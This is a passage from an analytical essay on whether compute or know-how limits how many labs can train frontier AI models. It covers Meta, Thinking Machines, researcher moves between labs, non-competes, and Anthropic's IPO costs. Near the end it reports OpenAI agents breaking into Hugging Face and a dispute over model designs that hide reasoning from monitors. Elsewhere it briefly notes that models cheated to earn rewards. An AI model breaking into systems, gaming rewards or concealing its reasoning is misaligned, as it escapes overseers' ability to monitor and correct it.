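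This suggests that Meta first learned to use its compute better and then used more of it. In 2025 it probably lacked know-how most, in the broad sense that includes good management. The case is weaker evidence of how many frontier teams there could be, because very few organisations start with Meta's chips or can spend $15 billion on catching up. A company with both apparently needs about nine months to produce a good model and a little over a year to get close to the best.

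In an essay published the day before Muse Spark came out, Epoch AI wrote that it remained to be seen how Meta's hiring spree would turn out.

Hiring also doesn't necessarily increase the number of capable teams, because it can weaken the teams that people leave. Meta, for example, hired a co-founder and at least three other early members of Thinking Machines, a start-up that was trying to build strong models of its own.

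### Laboratories founded by well-known researchers

If experienced people were the only scarce input, start-ups founded by famous researchers, known as "neolabs", should do well. Singh's *What are AI neolabs and why are they betting on safe superintelligence?* cites a count by The Economist of 29 neolabs founded over two years, which had raised a combined $23 billion. Fewer than 35% of them (at most ten) had released a commercial product, and only slightly more than half had published any code.

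Those figures don't measure how often newcomers fail to reach the frontier, though they look like a high failure rate. Many neolabs pursue long-term research and may never have planned to train a large general-purpose model. Some were also only months old. A company can also sell a useful product without training a frontier model, or the reverse.

Safe Superintelligence (SSI) is the most extreme case. Ilya Sutskever, formerly OpenAI's chief scientist, co-founded it in June 2024, and it raised $1 billion within four months. Nvidia later invested $5 billion, bringing SSI's reported funding to $8 billion. SSI says it has "one goal and one product: a safe superintelligence", so it aims to pass the frontier eventually but has no commercial reason to release anything before then. There seem to be no public test results for a model of its own, and it could be far ahead of what outsiders assume or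 have nothing that works. It has also lost one of its founders, Daniel Gross, to Meta.

Mira Murati, OpenAI's former chief technology officer, founded Thinking Machines in February 2025, and it raised $2 billion that July. Its first products let customers adapt existing models. In July 2026 it released Inkling, an open-weight model that it had trained from scratch. Artificial Analysis' *Thinking Machines has released Inkling, the new leading U.S. open weights model* (2026) gave Inkling 41 points on the company's index, three more than the previous best American open-weight model. Claude Fable 5 led the index that month with 60, and the Chinese open-weight model GLM-5.2 had 51. Seventeen months after its founding, a team of veterans with $2 billion had trained a model that was clearly behind both.

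But Thinking Machines wanted Inkling to be a good base for customers to adapt, and wasn't trying to build the strongest model. The programmer Simon Willison quotes the company's statement that Inkling is "not the strongest overall model available today, open or closed". Axios' *Mira Murati's Thinking Machines debuts first AI model* (2026) makes the same point, but adds that the company was already training more powerful successors.

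Compute may also have held Inkling back. According to Thinking Machines Lab's *Inkling* (2026), the model uses 41 billion parameters for each token, and the company trained it on 45 trillion tokens. The usual approximation gives

$$6 \times (41 \times 10^{9}) \times (45 \times 10^{12}) \approx 1.1 \times 10^{25}$$

operations. That is more than three times as many as DeepSeek used for V3, but only about a quarter of Epoch AI's speculative figure for o1, which OpenAI had released a year and a half earlier. The founders' experience didn't make up for this difference, if the figure for o1 is roughly right.

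Thinking Machines also used data generated by Moonshot's Kimi K2.5 in the last phase of training. That former OpenAI executives were learning from a Chinese open-weight model suggests that either their methods or their compute fell short. Their next release, Inkling 2 Small, uses fewer than half as many parameters per token as Inkling but scored higher. The company credits more efficient pre-training and a large reinforcement learning run with hundreds of thousands of coding tasks, as quoted in the Tribune's *Thinking Machines unveils Inkling 2 Small model with 594 billion parameters*. The team was evidently still learning, but it was also still releasing small models in November 2026, so it remains unclear how close to the frontier it could get.

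### Google and Microsoft

Google fell behind despite having both know-how and compute. It developed the transformer, the design behind modern language models, and had enormous computing resources, but OpenAI released ChatGPT first, and Google's initial answer, Bard, had a muddled launch. Google later recovered, and in April 2026 its Gemini 3.1 Pro was ahead of Muse Spark. By July, Kan and colleagues thought Google had faded again and that Meta could well overtake it within six months. At the end of October, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on a new version of Artificial Analysis' index (Artificial Analysis, 2026). A company's position in any one month is therefore a poor measure of its know-how.

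Microsoft had a great deal of compute and years of access to OpenAI's intellectual property, which should have included much of the secret knowledge that other newcomers lack. Kan and colleagues say it failed to use that access effectively and lost an early lead in coding assistants. But Microsoft had little reason to duplicate OpenAI's models, which it could already sell, and until late 2025 its contract restricted it from pursuing artificial general intelligence on its own. It may not have tried very hard, so its case is only weak evidence that documents and chips aren't enough to train a frontier model.

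Other owners of large clusters have found that rivals will pay well to use them. SpaceXAI, as xAI is now called, rents chips to Anthropic and Google for $26 billion a year, by Kan and colleagues' estimate. Renting out so much capacity makes sense if other laboratories can earn more with it than SpaceXAI can. A skilled team that can afford the rent also doesn't have to build its own data centre.

### Skill in routines and decisions

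A laboratory with talented researchers and plenty of chips may not produce a good model if it can't combine its researchers' work. Nathan Lambert, who helped train open models at the research institute Ai2, writes in Interconnects' *Managing frontier model training organizations (or teams)* that all the improvements have to go into a single model, so a few people must make the final decisions about its design and data. He says hiring more staff helps with collecting data and writing tests but doesn't speed up those decisions.

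A company can do a lot of good research and still fail to combine it into a model if each team fights to include its own contribution, or if a senior manager insists on a technique that the experiments don't support. Lambert advises laboratories to keep the core team small, preferably in one room, to train fewer models on a fixed schedule, and to expect some runs to fail and not overreact when they do. He also wants the people running experiments to tell managers what works.

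This kind of know-how belongs to the organisation and includes who may overrule whom and what evidence is enough to settle an argument. A researcher who changes jobs can describe the old employer's habits, but can't establish them in a company whose directors won't give up control. Hymans blamed much of the delay in later nuclear programmes on the same problem.

Lambert doesn't think that organisation matters more than compute. He names compute as the biggest bottleneck even for Tülu 3, a fairly small project at Ai2 to improve existing Llama models after pre-training. From mid-July to late November 2024, the team kept 100–600 GPUs busy and evaluated about 1,000 checkpoints. He estimates that a team doing such work all year round would have finished about a month sooner because it wouldn't have needed time to get started. Two to four focused engineers could now apply the published method,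 but pushing the frontier takes perhaps ten times the resources of repeating well-documented work.

Lambert's account of the leading laboratories is harder to check, because it draws on off-the-record conversations. It is also partly circular. He inferred from how quickly Anthropic, OpenAI, DeepSeek and Google were releasing good models that they had good cultures, so their success isn't independent evidence that culture matters. His comment on Meta is more useful. He wrote that the company still seemed to be looking for a culture that would make the most of its talent and resources. The essay doesn't mention Llama 4 and probably came out before it, in which case the comment was a good forecast.

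Meta's recovery is consistent with his account but doesn't confirm it, because the new unit hired its stars at about the same time as it began testing each generation of models before training a larger one. Meta also didn't end up with a single small team. Fortune reports that another unit worked alongside Wang's to build what an internal memo called a "data engine", and that many people saw this as Zuckerberg hedging his bets. According to Kan and colleagues, one of three computing specialists whom Meta hired from OpenAI in April 2026 had quit by July because of the culture in its infrastructure group. Staying near the frontier after its best-paid recruits left would be better evidence that the skill had become part of the organisation.

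### Placing the cases by compute and know-how

The table sorts the cases by whether the organisation had about as much compute as the leaders at the time and whether it already knew how to use that compute well. Know-how here includes management. A question mark marks a doubtful placement.

| | About as much compute as the leaders | Much less compute |
|---|---|---|
| **Strong know-how** | Google (2026), Meta (late 2026), xAI (2025)? | DeepSeek (2025), Moonshot (2025–26), Mistral (2024), Thinking Machines (2026)?, SSI? |
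| **Weaker know-how** | Meta (2025), Microsoft?, Amazon? | None of these cases |

xAI is doubtful because its models may have been inefficient for their size. Thinking Machines has experienced founders but hasn't yet produced a model that proves the team's skill, and SSI hasn't published enough for anyone to tell. Microsoft and Amazon may have held back for business reasons. Almost every other organisation in the world belongs in the bottom right cell, but nobody writes case studies about them.

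Among these organisations, only Mistral clearly had know-how without enough compute, and only Meta in 2025 clearly had compute without enough know-how. DeepSeek and Moonshot also had know-how and little compute, and counting them as short of compute would make compute the scarcer input by the test for the binding limit. But both came within half a year of the leaders, so by that standard they had enough compute.

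## Records of researchers moving between laboratories

Meta caught up partly by hiring people from OpenAI, which kept releasing leading models after they left, so there was one more team able to train frontier models. Most moves don't add a team. When a researcher leaves one leading laboratory for another, the move slightly weakens the first and strengthens the second, but both can still train frontier models. A move adds a team only if the new employer couldn't have trained a frontier model without the hire and the old employer still can.

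### Laboratories founded by people who had left others

Anthropic's founding added a team. Its founders, who left OpenAI around the end of 2020, included Tom Brown, the lead author of the GPT-3 paper, and Jared Kaplan, who had led research on how language models improve with more compute. Nick Joseph, who now runs Anthropic's pretraining, also came from OpenAI, according to TechRadar's *A founding member of OpenAI has joined Anthropic*. Hardly anyone outside OpenAI and Google had trained a model of GPT-3's size at the time, so the group took with them a good part of the world's experience training models that large. OpenAI still finished training GPT-4 in August 2022.

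Claude 3 Opus, Anthropic's first model that clearly matched GPT-4, was released in March 2024, about three years after the company was founded. The founders already knew how to train a very large model in 2021, so a lack of know-how probably explains little of that time. They still had to raise money, get chips and hire most of their staff.

Mistral's founders brought more recent experience. Guillaume Lample and Timothée Lacroix had worked on Meta's first Llama model, and Arthur Mensch had worked at DeepMind on how to balance a model's size against the amount of training data. Business Insider found in 2025 that 11 of the 14 researchers named on the first Llama paper had left Meta, several of them for Mistral. Meta trained the successful Llama 3 models after Mistral's founders had left, which suggests that these departures did not cause the failure of Llama 4.

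Thinking Machines shows that a new team can lose know-how as quickly as it gains it. Mira Murati built the company largely from OpenAI veterans, and NDTV Profit's *Joshua Gross Rejoins Meta From Thinking Machines Lab* says Meta has since reportedly hired five of its founding members. OpenAI rehired other senior staff. Thinking Machines replaced its chief technology officer with Soumith Chintala, who created the software library PyTorch at Meta, and grew to around 130 employees. The departures didn't stop the company from training models, since it released Inkling after most of them, but they may have kept it further from the frontier.

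Some researchers who joined Thinking Machines have moved several times. John Schulman, a co-founder of OpenAI, spent a few months at Anthropic before joining. Luke Metz left OpenAI in 2024 to join Murati, returned to OpenAI in early 2026, and went to Meta that August (Fried, 2026, *Meta hires OpenAI veteran Luke Metz*). A record of only his latest move would show a transfer from OpenAI to Meta, but he could also have told Meta about Thinking Machines' methods.

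Noam Shazeer left Google in 2021 to co-found the chatbot company Character.AI, which trained its own models. Google brought him back in 2024, along with his co-founder and part of their research team, in a deal reportedly worth $2.7 billion. Character.AI then moved towards using other developers' models.

### The best-known moves of 2026

| Researcher | Left | Joined | Announced in 2026 | Was the new employer already near the frontier? |
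|---|---|---|---|---|
| Andrej Karpathy | Eureka Labs, his education start-up | Anthropic | May | Yes |
| Ross Nordeen | xAI | Anthropic | May | Yes |
| Noam Shazeer | Google | OpenAI | June | Yes |
| John Jumper | Google DeepMind | Anthropic | June | Yes |
| Luke Metz | OpenAI | Meta | August | Yes, recently |
| David Silver | Google DeepMind | Ineffable Intelligence, which he founded | Early in the year | No |

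Only Silver went to a new team. He led the work on AlphaGo, the program that beat the best human Go players. Mint's *Google DeepMind loses Nobel laureate John Jumper to Anthropic* reports that his company is pursuing reinforcement learning rather than large language models. The company may matter a great deal if that approach works, but it isn't another developer of the kind of model that DeepSeek or Anthropic trains.

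The table probably exaggerates how much of the movement is shuffling, because newspapers prefer to report on Nobel laureates going to famous companies. An engineer who has kept a large cluster running for three years and then joins a little-known start-up gets no article, although that move might do more to create a capable team. Even the trade press concentrates on senior people, though some of them work on infrastructure. The list in Haranas (2026), *Anthropic’s 5 Huge Hires From OpenAI, Google, Microsoft And xAI In 2026*, includes Microsoft's president of AI platforms and Meta's former head of data-centre construction, which shows that laboratories also compete for people who build and run infrastructure.

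It is also hard to tell how much a famous researcher contributed. The Straits Times' *Google Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer to leave for rival ChatGPT's OpenAI* describes Shazeer as a key figure in helping Gemini close the gap with ChatGPT. But The Decoder's *Google's Gemini co-lead Noam Shazeer joins OpenAI after two-year return stint* says Google rehired him specifically to improve its reasoning models, which still hadn't caught up with those of OpenAI and Anthropic. About four months after he announced his departure, Google's Gemini 4 Carbon took first place on Artificial Analysis' index. Much of the work on it must have started before he left, and he had co-led Gemini with Jeff Dean and Oriol Vinyals. Its success therefore doesn't show that Google could do without him for long.

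Jumper is best known for AlphaFold, but Mint reports that he was most recently working on AI coding tools at Google, which was trying to catch up with Anthropic in that area. When he joined Anthropic, he could therefore tell it what Google had tried, though Anthropic was already ahead.

### Trapit Bansal at OpenAI and Meta

Bansal's career is a better test of whether one person can bring a lab a skill it lacks. He joined OpenAI in 2022, worked on reinforcement learning with Ilya Sutskever, and became a main contributor to o1. He moved to Meta in June 2025, when Meta had no major reasoning model.

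The basic method for training reasoning models was already public when Bansal joined Meta, because DeepSeek had published its paper on R1 five months earlier. From his time at OpenAI, Bansal could add what such a paper leaves out, such as which variants OpenAI had tried and dropped, how long a promising run could look like a failure, and how models had cheated to earn rewards. Meta released Muse Spark ten months after he arrived. Anthropic had been much quicker, releasing its first reasoning model, Claude 3.7 Sonnet, about five months after OpenAI previewed o1. A laboratory whose other methods already work well may need only the idea, whereas Meta had to rebuild most of its training process even with an expert on staff.

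Nobody outside Meta can separate Bansal's contribution from those of the dozen or more researchers Meta hired at about the same time. He left in November 2026, about seventeen months after joining and a month after the Muse Wonder models came out. Andrew Tulloch, one of the Thinking Machines co-founders Meta had recruited, had already decided to leave. Albergotti (2026), in *AI researcher Andrew Tulloch is leaving Meta*, reports that Tulloch delayed his departure until the company had launched Muse.

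These departures will show whether Meta's staff learned what the recruits knew. If the models Meta starts training in 2027 stay near the frontier, the recruits passed on their skill in less than a year and a half. The models it released in 2026 can't settle this, because the recruits were there for most of the work.

### Xiaomi and Tencent

Two large Chinese companies put researchers from stronger laboratories in charge of their models. Xiaomi, which makes phones and cars, hired Luo Fuli, one of the developers of DeepSeek-V2, to lead its MiMo team. Tencent, which runs the messaging service WeChat, hired Yao Shunyu from OpenAI, where he had worked on AI agents. It named him chief AI scientist in December 2025.

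Xiaomi's models changed a lot, but the company already had a team before Luo joined. That team released MiMo-7B, a small reasoning model, in April 2025, more than six months before she announced her move. MiMo-V2-Flash followed in December 2025.

| Model | Parameters used per token | Training tokens | Approximate operations |
|---|---|---|---|
| MiMo-7B | 7 billion | 25 trillion | $1.1 \times 10^{24}$ |
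| MiMo-V2-Flash | 15 billion | 27 trillion | $2.4 \times 10^{24}$ |

The training compute only a little more than doubled, but the newer model has 309 billion parameters in total and uses a small part of them for each token. DeepSeek had built its V2 model in the same general way, so Luo had relevant experience. But MiMo-V2-Flash saves memory differently, by letting most of its layers look only at nearby text, whereas DeepSeek compresses what its models store about earlier text. In March 2026 Xiaomi followed with MiMo-V2-Pro, which has about a trillion parameters. Xiaomi had first previewed it anonymously, and some users guessed that it was DeepSeek's next model.

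Xiaomi released MiMo-V2-Flash five weeks after Luo's announcement, which is too little time to design and train such a model. Either she had started earlier or the team had done much of the work without her. The Chinese press had reported a year earlier that Xiaomi was trying to hire her, so outsiders cannot tell for certain which models were made before she arrived and which after. Xiaomi could also read DeepSeek's papers, which Moonshot used to build Kimi K2, so Luo may have sped up Xiaomi's rise without being necessary to it.

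Tencent's case is less clear. It had been training its Hunyuan models since 2023 and had plenty of money and engineers, but its models attracted less attention than those of DeepSeek or Alibaba. Yao took over its language-model department and the one that builds its training infrastructure. Tencent rebuilt that infrastructure before releasing a preview of Hy3, its next main model, in April 2026. Yao was known for research on how models use tools and plan, not for pretraining, so his authority to reorganise two departments may have mattered as much as any knowledge he brought from OpenAI.

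DeepSeek and OpenAI both remained strong after these moves. If Xiaomi and Tencent stay within half a year of the leaders, the moves will have helped two companies that already had the chips become able to train frontier models. Xiaomi and Tencent also publish the weights of at least some of their models, so they would join the releaser pool, the set of developers able to train a frontier model and publish its weights.

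### Counts of who stays and who leaves

The most cited figures on staff retention come from a 2025 report by SignalFire, a venture-capital firm that tracks careers through online profiles. SignalFire found that, among people hired at least two years earlier, 80% of those at Anthropic stayed for at least two years, compared with 78% at Google DeepMind, 67% at OpenAI and 64% at Meta. Engineers were eight times as likely to leave OpenAI for Anthropic as to move the other way, and almost eleven times as likely to leave DeepMind for Anthropic as the reverse.

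At OpenAI's rate, a laboratory that hired 1,000 people would lose about 330 within two years, more than twice the size of DeepSeek's core team in early 2025. Most of the 330 would never have led any part of a training run, since the figures cover every kind of employee. Still, the number of people with some experience at a leading laboratory must be growing far faster than the number of teams that can train frontier models. This difference is consistent with the view that something other than people, most likely compute, stops most of those who leave from starting their own teams. It is also consistent with only a few dozen people at each laboratory having the skill that matters and seldom leaving.

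SignalFire's data aren't enough to choose between these explanations. People write their own profiles, often update them late or describe their work vaguely, and researchers at secretive companies have reason to say little. LinkedIn closed its Chinese service in 2023, so the data probably miss most moves between Chinese laboratories. The report also predates Meta's hiring campaign and all of 2026. A ratio of moves between two laboratories also leaves out people who join new ones.

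Shared names can also cause errors in counts of researchers' moves. A second researcher called Yao Shunyu left Anthropic for Google DeepMind in 2025, at about the time his namesake was leaving OpenAI, and an automatic count could easily treat them as one person. The Hoover Institution's figures on where DeepSeek's authors had worked are vulnerable to the same error.

### What a researcher can take along

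xAI's lawsuit against OpenAI contains an unusually detailed list of what a laboratory believes its staff must leave behind. Tishler (2025), in *XAI Files Amended Complaint Against OpenAI*, summarizes it. xAI claimed the source code and design of its Grok models as trade secrets, along with the way it trained and fine-tuned them. The list also covered how it divided work among GPUs and how it handled cabling, power and cooling in its data centres, as well as suppliers' prices and plans for future research.

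Much of this is of little use to someone who only remembers it. A researcher can recall that software kept a cluster running by moving jobs off failing machines, but not the hundreds of thousands of lines of code that did it. The new employer has to write that software again or buy something similar, and it also needs its own data, chips and internal tests. Meta spent nine months rebuilding, which suggests roughly how long this takes when money isn't a constraint.

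Researchers who change laboratories take with them their memory of what failed, which is hard to get any other way because papers mostly report what worked. Ablations and debugging took 37% of the GPU-hours that Hugging Face used on SmolLM3, so someone who already knew how every experiment would turn out could have saved at most that share. In practice a veteran would save less, because results change with the size of the model and the data. The possible saving is larger at a leading laboratory, where experiments use more compute than the final runs.

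Judgement is harder to measure. Hugging Face's engineers recognised a badly shuffled dataset from the shape of a curve because they had seen one like it years before. A recruit with such experience can tell a new team to keep going when an experiment first fails. Recruits also know whom else to hire. Google hired part of Shazeer's old team along with him, which may help preserve skills that depend on a group.

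More specific knowledge goes out of date faster. Suppose better methods cut the compute needed for a given result to a third every year. A researcher who remembers last year's recipe exactly would need three times as much compute as the leaders to get the same result, and nine times as much after two years. A remembered learning rate may be useless as soon as the model's design changes, but the ability to tell a bug from a bad idea should stay useful much longer.

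Laboratories evidently think some of a researcher's know-how lasts. Karpathy had been running an education company for about two years when Anthropic hired him, so he can't have brought many current secrets. Observer's *Dario Amodei Hires OpenAI Co-Founder Andrej Karpathy in Major Talent Win* (2026) says he joined the pretraining team to build a group that uses Claude to speed up pretraining research. He has also put some of his know-how into popular online courses that strangers can use.

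### Legal limits on moving

California law has voided almost all non-compete clauses since the nineteenth century, and since 2024 this has included clauses signed in other states. An engineer can therefore leave OpenAI and start at Anthropic within days. Californian courts also refuse to bar someone from a job merely because they would inevitably use what they already know.

Britain allows non-compete clauses if they are reasonable. Business Insider reported in April 2025 that Google DeepMind held some of its British staff to clauses lasting up to a year, while continuing to pay them. The best open-weight models trail the best closed ones by about four months, so after a year a recruit would bring few secrets that still mattered. The recruit would still bring their judgement, which the clause only delays.

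Evidence from other industries suggests that non-competes slow movement without stopping it. Michigan began enforcing them in 1985, apparently by accident, when it repealed an old law. Matt Marx, Deborah Strumsky and Lee Fleming (2009) found in *Mobility, Skills, and the Michigan Non-Compete Experiment* that Michigan inventors changed employers about 8% less often afterwards, relative to inventors in states that still didn't enforce non-competes. AI laboratories offer much larger rewards for moving, so non-competes could affect them differently.

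Companies in California can still sue over trade secrets, but xAI's case shows that this does little to prevent hiring. xAI sued OpenAI in September 2025, claiming that eight former employees had taken source code and other confidential information when they left for OpenAI. Judge Rita Lin dismissed the suit in February 2026, writing, "Notably absent are allegations about the conduct of OpenAI itself" (Qazinform, *Federal judge dismisses xAI lawsuit against OpenAI over alleged trade secret theft*). She allowed xAI to try again.

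The revised complaint relied heavily on allegations about Xuechen Li, an engineer who had given a presentation while OpenAI was recruiting him. The Straits Times' *OpenAI wins dismissal of trade secret lawsuit by Elon Musk's xAI* reports that Judge Lin dismissed the complaint for good on 15 June. She found that xAI had failed to show that Li disclosed any secrets in the presentation, or that OpenAI had induced him to misuse them. Free Press Journal's *Elon Musk's xAI Trade Secret Lawsuit Against OpenAI Dismissed By US Judge* reports her reasoning that asking a candidate about past work is not the same as asking for secrets. xAI is suing Li separately, and he denies wrongdoing.

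The ruling means that a company that hires from a rival and asks ordinary interview questions runs little legal risk, at least without evidence that it sought or used stolen files. The engineers face a much larger risk, and the ruling doesn't establish that nobody took anything. Such suits probably discourage people from copying code but leave them free to use what they have learned.

### Travel limits in China

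In May 2026 Bloomberg reported that the Chinese government had begun requiring some leading AI staff at private companies such as Alibaba and DeepSeek to get approval before travelling abroad. The authorities choose people by their apparent importance to the country as well as their rank, according to The Straits Times' *China expands travel curbs to top AI talent at private firms*. The Business Times' *China broadens travel curbs to encompass family of top AI talent* (2026) reports that by September they had extended the requirement to the spouses and children of certain executives. Separate rules that took effect on 15 September let the government impose exit bans on people it considers a danger to industrial or technological security.

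The reports of these approval requirements rely on unnamed sources and don't give the number of people covered, so it is too early to judge how well the requirements work. The requirements would not stop an engineer from moving from DeepSeek to Xiaomi, so they can slow the spread of know-how to other countries but not the growth in the number of Chinese teams. They may also backfire. The Straits Times notes that ambitious engineers may now have to choose between staying in China and leaving early in their careers, and researchers like Yao who have worked abroad may hesitate to return.

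### Secrecy inside the laboratories

A laboratory can also limit how much each employee knows or whom they may talk to. In 2024, OpenAI reportedly fired two safety researchers, Leopold Aschenbrenner and Pavel Izmailov, for allegedly leaking information. Around the start of October 2026, it dismissed three more, Tomek Korbak, Mikita Balesni and Jasmine Wang.

These dismissals followed a dispute in which Balesni and others urged OpenAI not to adopt new model designs that would hide more of a model's reasoning from the people monitoring it. On 1 September the news site The Information reported that GPT-6 Astra used a new technique of that kind, and OpenAI began investigating the leak. According to *The signal chats that cost OpenAI researchers their jobs*, a Wall Street Journal article reprinted by Hindustan Times, the company suspected the three of passing information to Ryan Greenblatt, then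 chief scientist at the nonprofit Redwood Research. Investigators examined their phones and found that some of the three had used disappearing messages.

OpenAI says the three safety researchers it fired broke clear policies on handling sensitive information. In a statement reproduced in Financial Express' *OpenAI defends firing three safety researchers after ‘significant breach of trust’*, its research leaders wrote that the investigation had found a serious breach beyond what the researchers described in their open letter, and that the firings had nothing to do with raising safety concerns. A spokeswoman said OpenAI hadn't approved the use of the messaging app Signal, but that this wasn't the only reason for the firings.

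The researchers deny leaking anything and say OpenAI never gave them a written explanation. Balesni says the company had authorized him to discuss the proposal with Greenblatt, and that he removed the secrets from it before sharing it. Greenblatt also denies being the source. Korbak was OpenAI's main technical contact with METR during its investigation of the July attack in which OpenAI's agents broke into Hugging Face. "To be clear, talking to METR was my job," he wrote in a post quoted by The Indian Express' *OpenAI defends firing of 3 AI safety researchers* (2026). He believes OpenAI dismissed him for warning that it was losing the ability to monitor its agents' reasoning. Wang says the company told her she had repeatedly accessed an executive's email. She says she had asked it to remove her access almost a year earlier, and that she reported the one sensitive message she opened by mistake.

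OpenAI hasn't published its evidence, so outsiders can't tell which account is right. In both accounts, the company treats its model designs as some of its most important secrets. Anthropic seems to take a similar view. When it gave METR's staff access much like that of its own employees, it told those employees not to share model architectures with METR because of the high risk of leaks.

Strict secrecy also harms the laboratory. In their letter, the three researchers said former colleagues had become afraid to speak, and Engadget's *Fired OpenAI safety researchers dispute their dismissals in open letter* reports that they feared OpenAI would use the case to stop working with outside auditors. If engineers also become reluctant to talk to each other, each will have less know-how to take to a rival, but they will also learn less from one another's failed experiments. In this case, secrecy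 also failed to keep the main fact from competitors. Whoever the source was, they learned from The Information's story that OpenAI might have found a new technique worth looking for.

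## Spending figures and statistical estimates of people against compute

Laboratories compete for researchers, but they spend more on the chips those researchers use. Anthropic's *Form S-1 Registration Statement* (2026), the prospectus it filed on 26 October before selling shares to the public, allows an unusually detailed comparison of the two costs.

In the first half of 2026, Anthropic spent $8.95 billion on compute and infrastructure. According to Tom's Hardware's *Anthropic’s IPO filing shows most of its compute goes to R&D*, $2.38 billion of this went to serving customers, and at most another $640 million went to free access to Claude. That leaves at least $5.93 billion, about two-thirds of the total, for training, research and the company's own use of Claude. NDTV Profit reports that Anthropic recorded $2.2 billion of stock-based pay over the same six months.

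Anthropic's staff costs include salaries, benefits and payroll taxes as well as stock. TechRadar's *Anthropic employee wages are now costing the AI giant over $100,000* puts the total at $4.8 billion for the first nine months of 2026, including $1.711 billion in the third quarter. That leaves about $3.1 billion for the first half, roughly a third of what Anthropic spent on compute in that period. In the third quarter, compute cost about $10 billion, according to Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic Heads Into IPO With $567M Operating Loss, 1,127% Revenue Growth*, almost six times the recorded cost of staff.

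### Share awards missing from the accounts

The recorded figures leave out a large part of what Anthropic had promised its employees. Many employees hold restricted stock units, which give them shares only if they stay, usually for four years, and the company lists its shares. Before the listing, Anthropic didn't consider the second condition probable in the accounting sense, so it recorded no expense for these awards, even though employees were already working toward them.

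NDTV Profit reports that if the listing had happened on 30 June, Anthropic would have recorded a $2.9 billion expense for work staff had already done. Adding that to personnel costs for the first half of 2026 nearly doubles them, to about $6 billion, and compute then costs only one and a half times as much as staff. This somewhat overstates staff costs for the period, because part of the $2.9 billion was probably for work done before 2026.

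Anthropic had yet to record another $23.7 billion of expense for these awards, which it would recognize as employees worked over a weighted average of 2.1 years, and $3.1 billion for other kinds of stock award. Spread evenly, the $23.7 billion comes to about $11 billion a year, compared with the annual rate of $4.4 billion at which Anthropic recorded stock-based pay in the first half. Hindustan Times' *Anthropic CEO vows not to compromise on AI safety after record IPO* reports that the shares began trading on 19 November, so the fourth-quarter accounts should include the first of these charges.

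Even then the accounts will understate what employees receive, because accounting rules value an award on the day the company grants it. Someone who joined when Anthropic was worth a small fraction of its current value of about $2 trillion has gained far more than the company will report as pay. A rival trying to hire that person has to compete with the present value of any shares they would lose by leaving.

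The comparison also mixes different kinds of spending. Anthropic's roughly 5,300 employees include salespeople and lawyers, and its compute includes chips used to serve customers. If half of the staff costs recorded in the first half of the year went to research and engineering, which is only a guess, the $5.93 billion of compute for training, research and internal use cost nearly four times as much as the people using it. Adding half of the $2.9 billion to those staff costs lowers the ratio to about two. Compute is the larger cost under any plausible assumption, but by much less than in the headline figures.

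### Why a larger bill doesn't identify the scarcer input

How much a company spends on an input, in dollars or as a share of its budget, doesn't show how hard that input is for others to get. Suppose a laboratory spends $900 million on chips that anyone can rent at the going rate, and $100 million on ten engineers, the only people who can use those chips to train a frontier model. A second company with a billion dollars could rent the same chips and still fail, because the engineers already work for the first laboratory. Know-how would then limit how many teams could train frontier models, even though it accounts for a tenth of the laboratory's spending.

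Spending figures leave out some know-how and count some of it as compute. If nobody with a certain skill will change jobs, no company records a payment for hiring them. If a team learns something through experiments, the cost appears as compute. Part of Anthropic's compute bill also replaces wages, since Claude now does work that employees used to do. Rai reports in *Anthropic's internal Claude usage value exceeds monthly employee costs* that the value of the company's internal Claude use, at the prices customers pay, overtook its monthly personnel costs excluding stock in April 2026.

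The price a company pays for a little more of a resource, and whether it can get more at all, are better signs of scarcity. By those signs, Anthropic was short of compute. When customer demand exceeded the capacity it had ordered in advance, it bought more at short notice. Rijo (2026), in *Anthropic swings to $567m Q3 operating loss on $5bn of short-term compute*, quotes the amended prospectus of 2 November, which says that such compute "currently costs significantly more" than compute under multi-year contracts. Anthropic bought $5 billion of it in the third quarter, a main reason its second-quarter operating profit of $974 million turned into a loss.

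Anthropic also could not always buy as much compute as it wanted. In a draft of its prospectus, it said that Amazon, Google and Microsoft increasingly saw it as a competitor and had been unwilling to supply all the capacity it required, according to a Wall Street Journal report summarized in Asianet Newsable's *Anthropic’s New Prospectus Shows Revenue Is Growing Fast*. Anthropic has since committed to spending about $895 billion, nearly all of it on compute and infrastructure. Nolan (2026), in *Anthropic’s growth slowed and costs jumped in the third quarter*, suggests that the price of short-term compute is part of the reason for this commitment.

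But the shortage was partly of chips for serving customers. A developer that only wants to train one frontier model and publish its weights doesn't need to serve millions of people, so it could face a much milder shortage.

Anthropic's cost per employee also rose by about 30% in the year to the third quarter. Its personnel costs were 3.5 times those of a year earlier, while its headcount, according to Financial Express' *Anthropic revised S-1*, was about 2.7 times as large. Some of the increase per employee probably reflects the sharp rise in the value of the company's stock rather than a growing shortage of skilled people.

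Anthropic's accounts have a more basic limitation as evidence about the number of frontier teams. They show what a company wants more of when it already knows how to train frontier models, and an organization that has never trained one might need something else.

### Ordinary pay and the cost of experiments

Typical researchers' pay is easier to compare across companies than the packages worth hundreds of millions of dollars that Meta offered a few star researchers. Epoch AI estimates that junior research scientists at OpenAI and Anthropic earn around $350,000 a year, about twice DeepSeek's $100,000–200,000 after adjusting for China's lower cost of living.

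Raising the pay of 150 people, the size of DeepSeek's core team in early 2025, to the American level would cost roughly $20–40 million a year, while closing the gap in compute would cost billions. Epoch AI estimates that Anthropic spent over ten times as much on compute in 2025 as MiniMax and Zhipu AI combined. Anthropic spent $7.3 billion on infrastructure that year, so if the estimate is right, the two Chinese developers together spent less than $730 million and would have needed more than $6.5 billion extra to match Anthropic.

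This suggests that compute is harder to obtain than people, but only if the people a newcomer needs are junior researchers. Universities produce new junior researchers every year, but not engineers who have already run a cluster of 100,000 GPUs. Even the gap in junior pay may partly result from the gap in compute, because a researcher who can run ten experiments a week is worth more to an employer than an equally good one who can run one.

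MiniMax and Zhipu AI, like the leading laboratories, use most of their research and training compute for experiments, even though they can read other developers' published work. If published methods and hired staff had given them all the know-how they needed, they could have put most of their compute into final runs. They either had to test other people's methods or were looking for new ones. In both cases they used compute to gain know-how, and a study that counts only the compute in finished models leaves out the compute used this way.

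### A regression on 809 models

Mertens and colleagues tried to measure directly how much of a model's performance comes from compute and how much from its developer's technique. They collected 809 language models released between October 2022 and March 2025, with each model's training compute and its score on MMLU-Pro, a multiple-choice test of academic knowledge. Then they fitted the equation

$$\ln\left(\frac{y_i}{1-y_i}\right) = \beta_0 + \beta_c \log(c_i) + \delta_t + \nu_j + \varepsilon_i.$$

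On the left, $y_i$ is the score of model $i$ as a fraction. The logarithm turns it into log-odds, which are zero at a score of 50% and rise without limit as the score approaches 100%. This is useful because going from 90% to 95% on a test usually takes more improvement than going from 50% to 55%.

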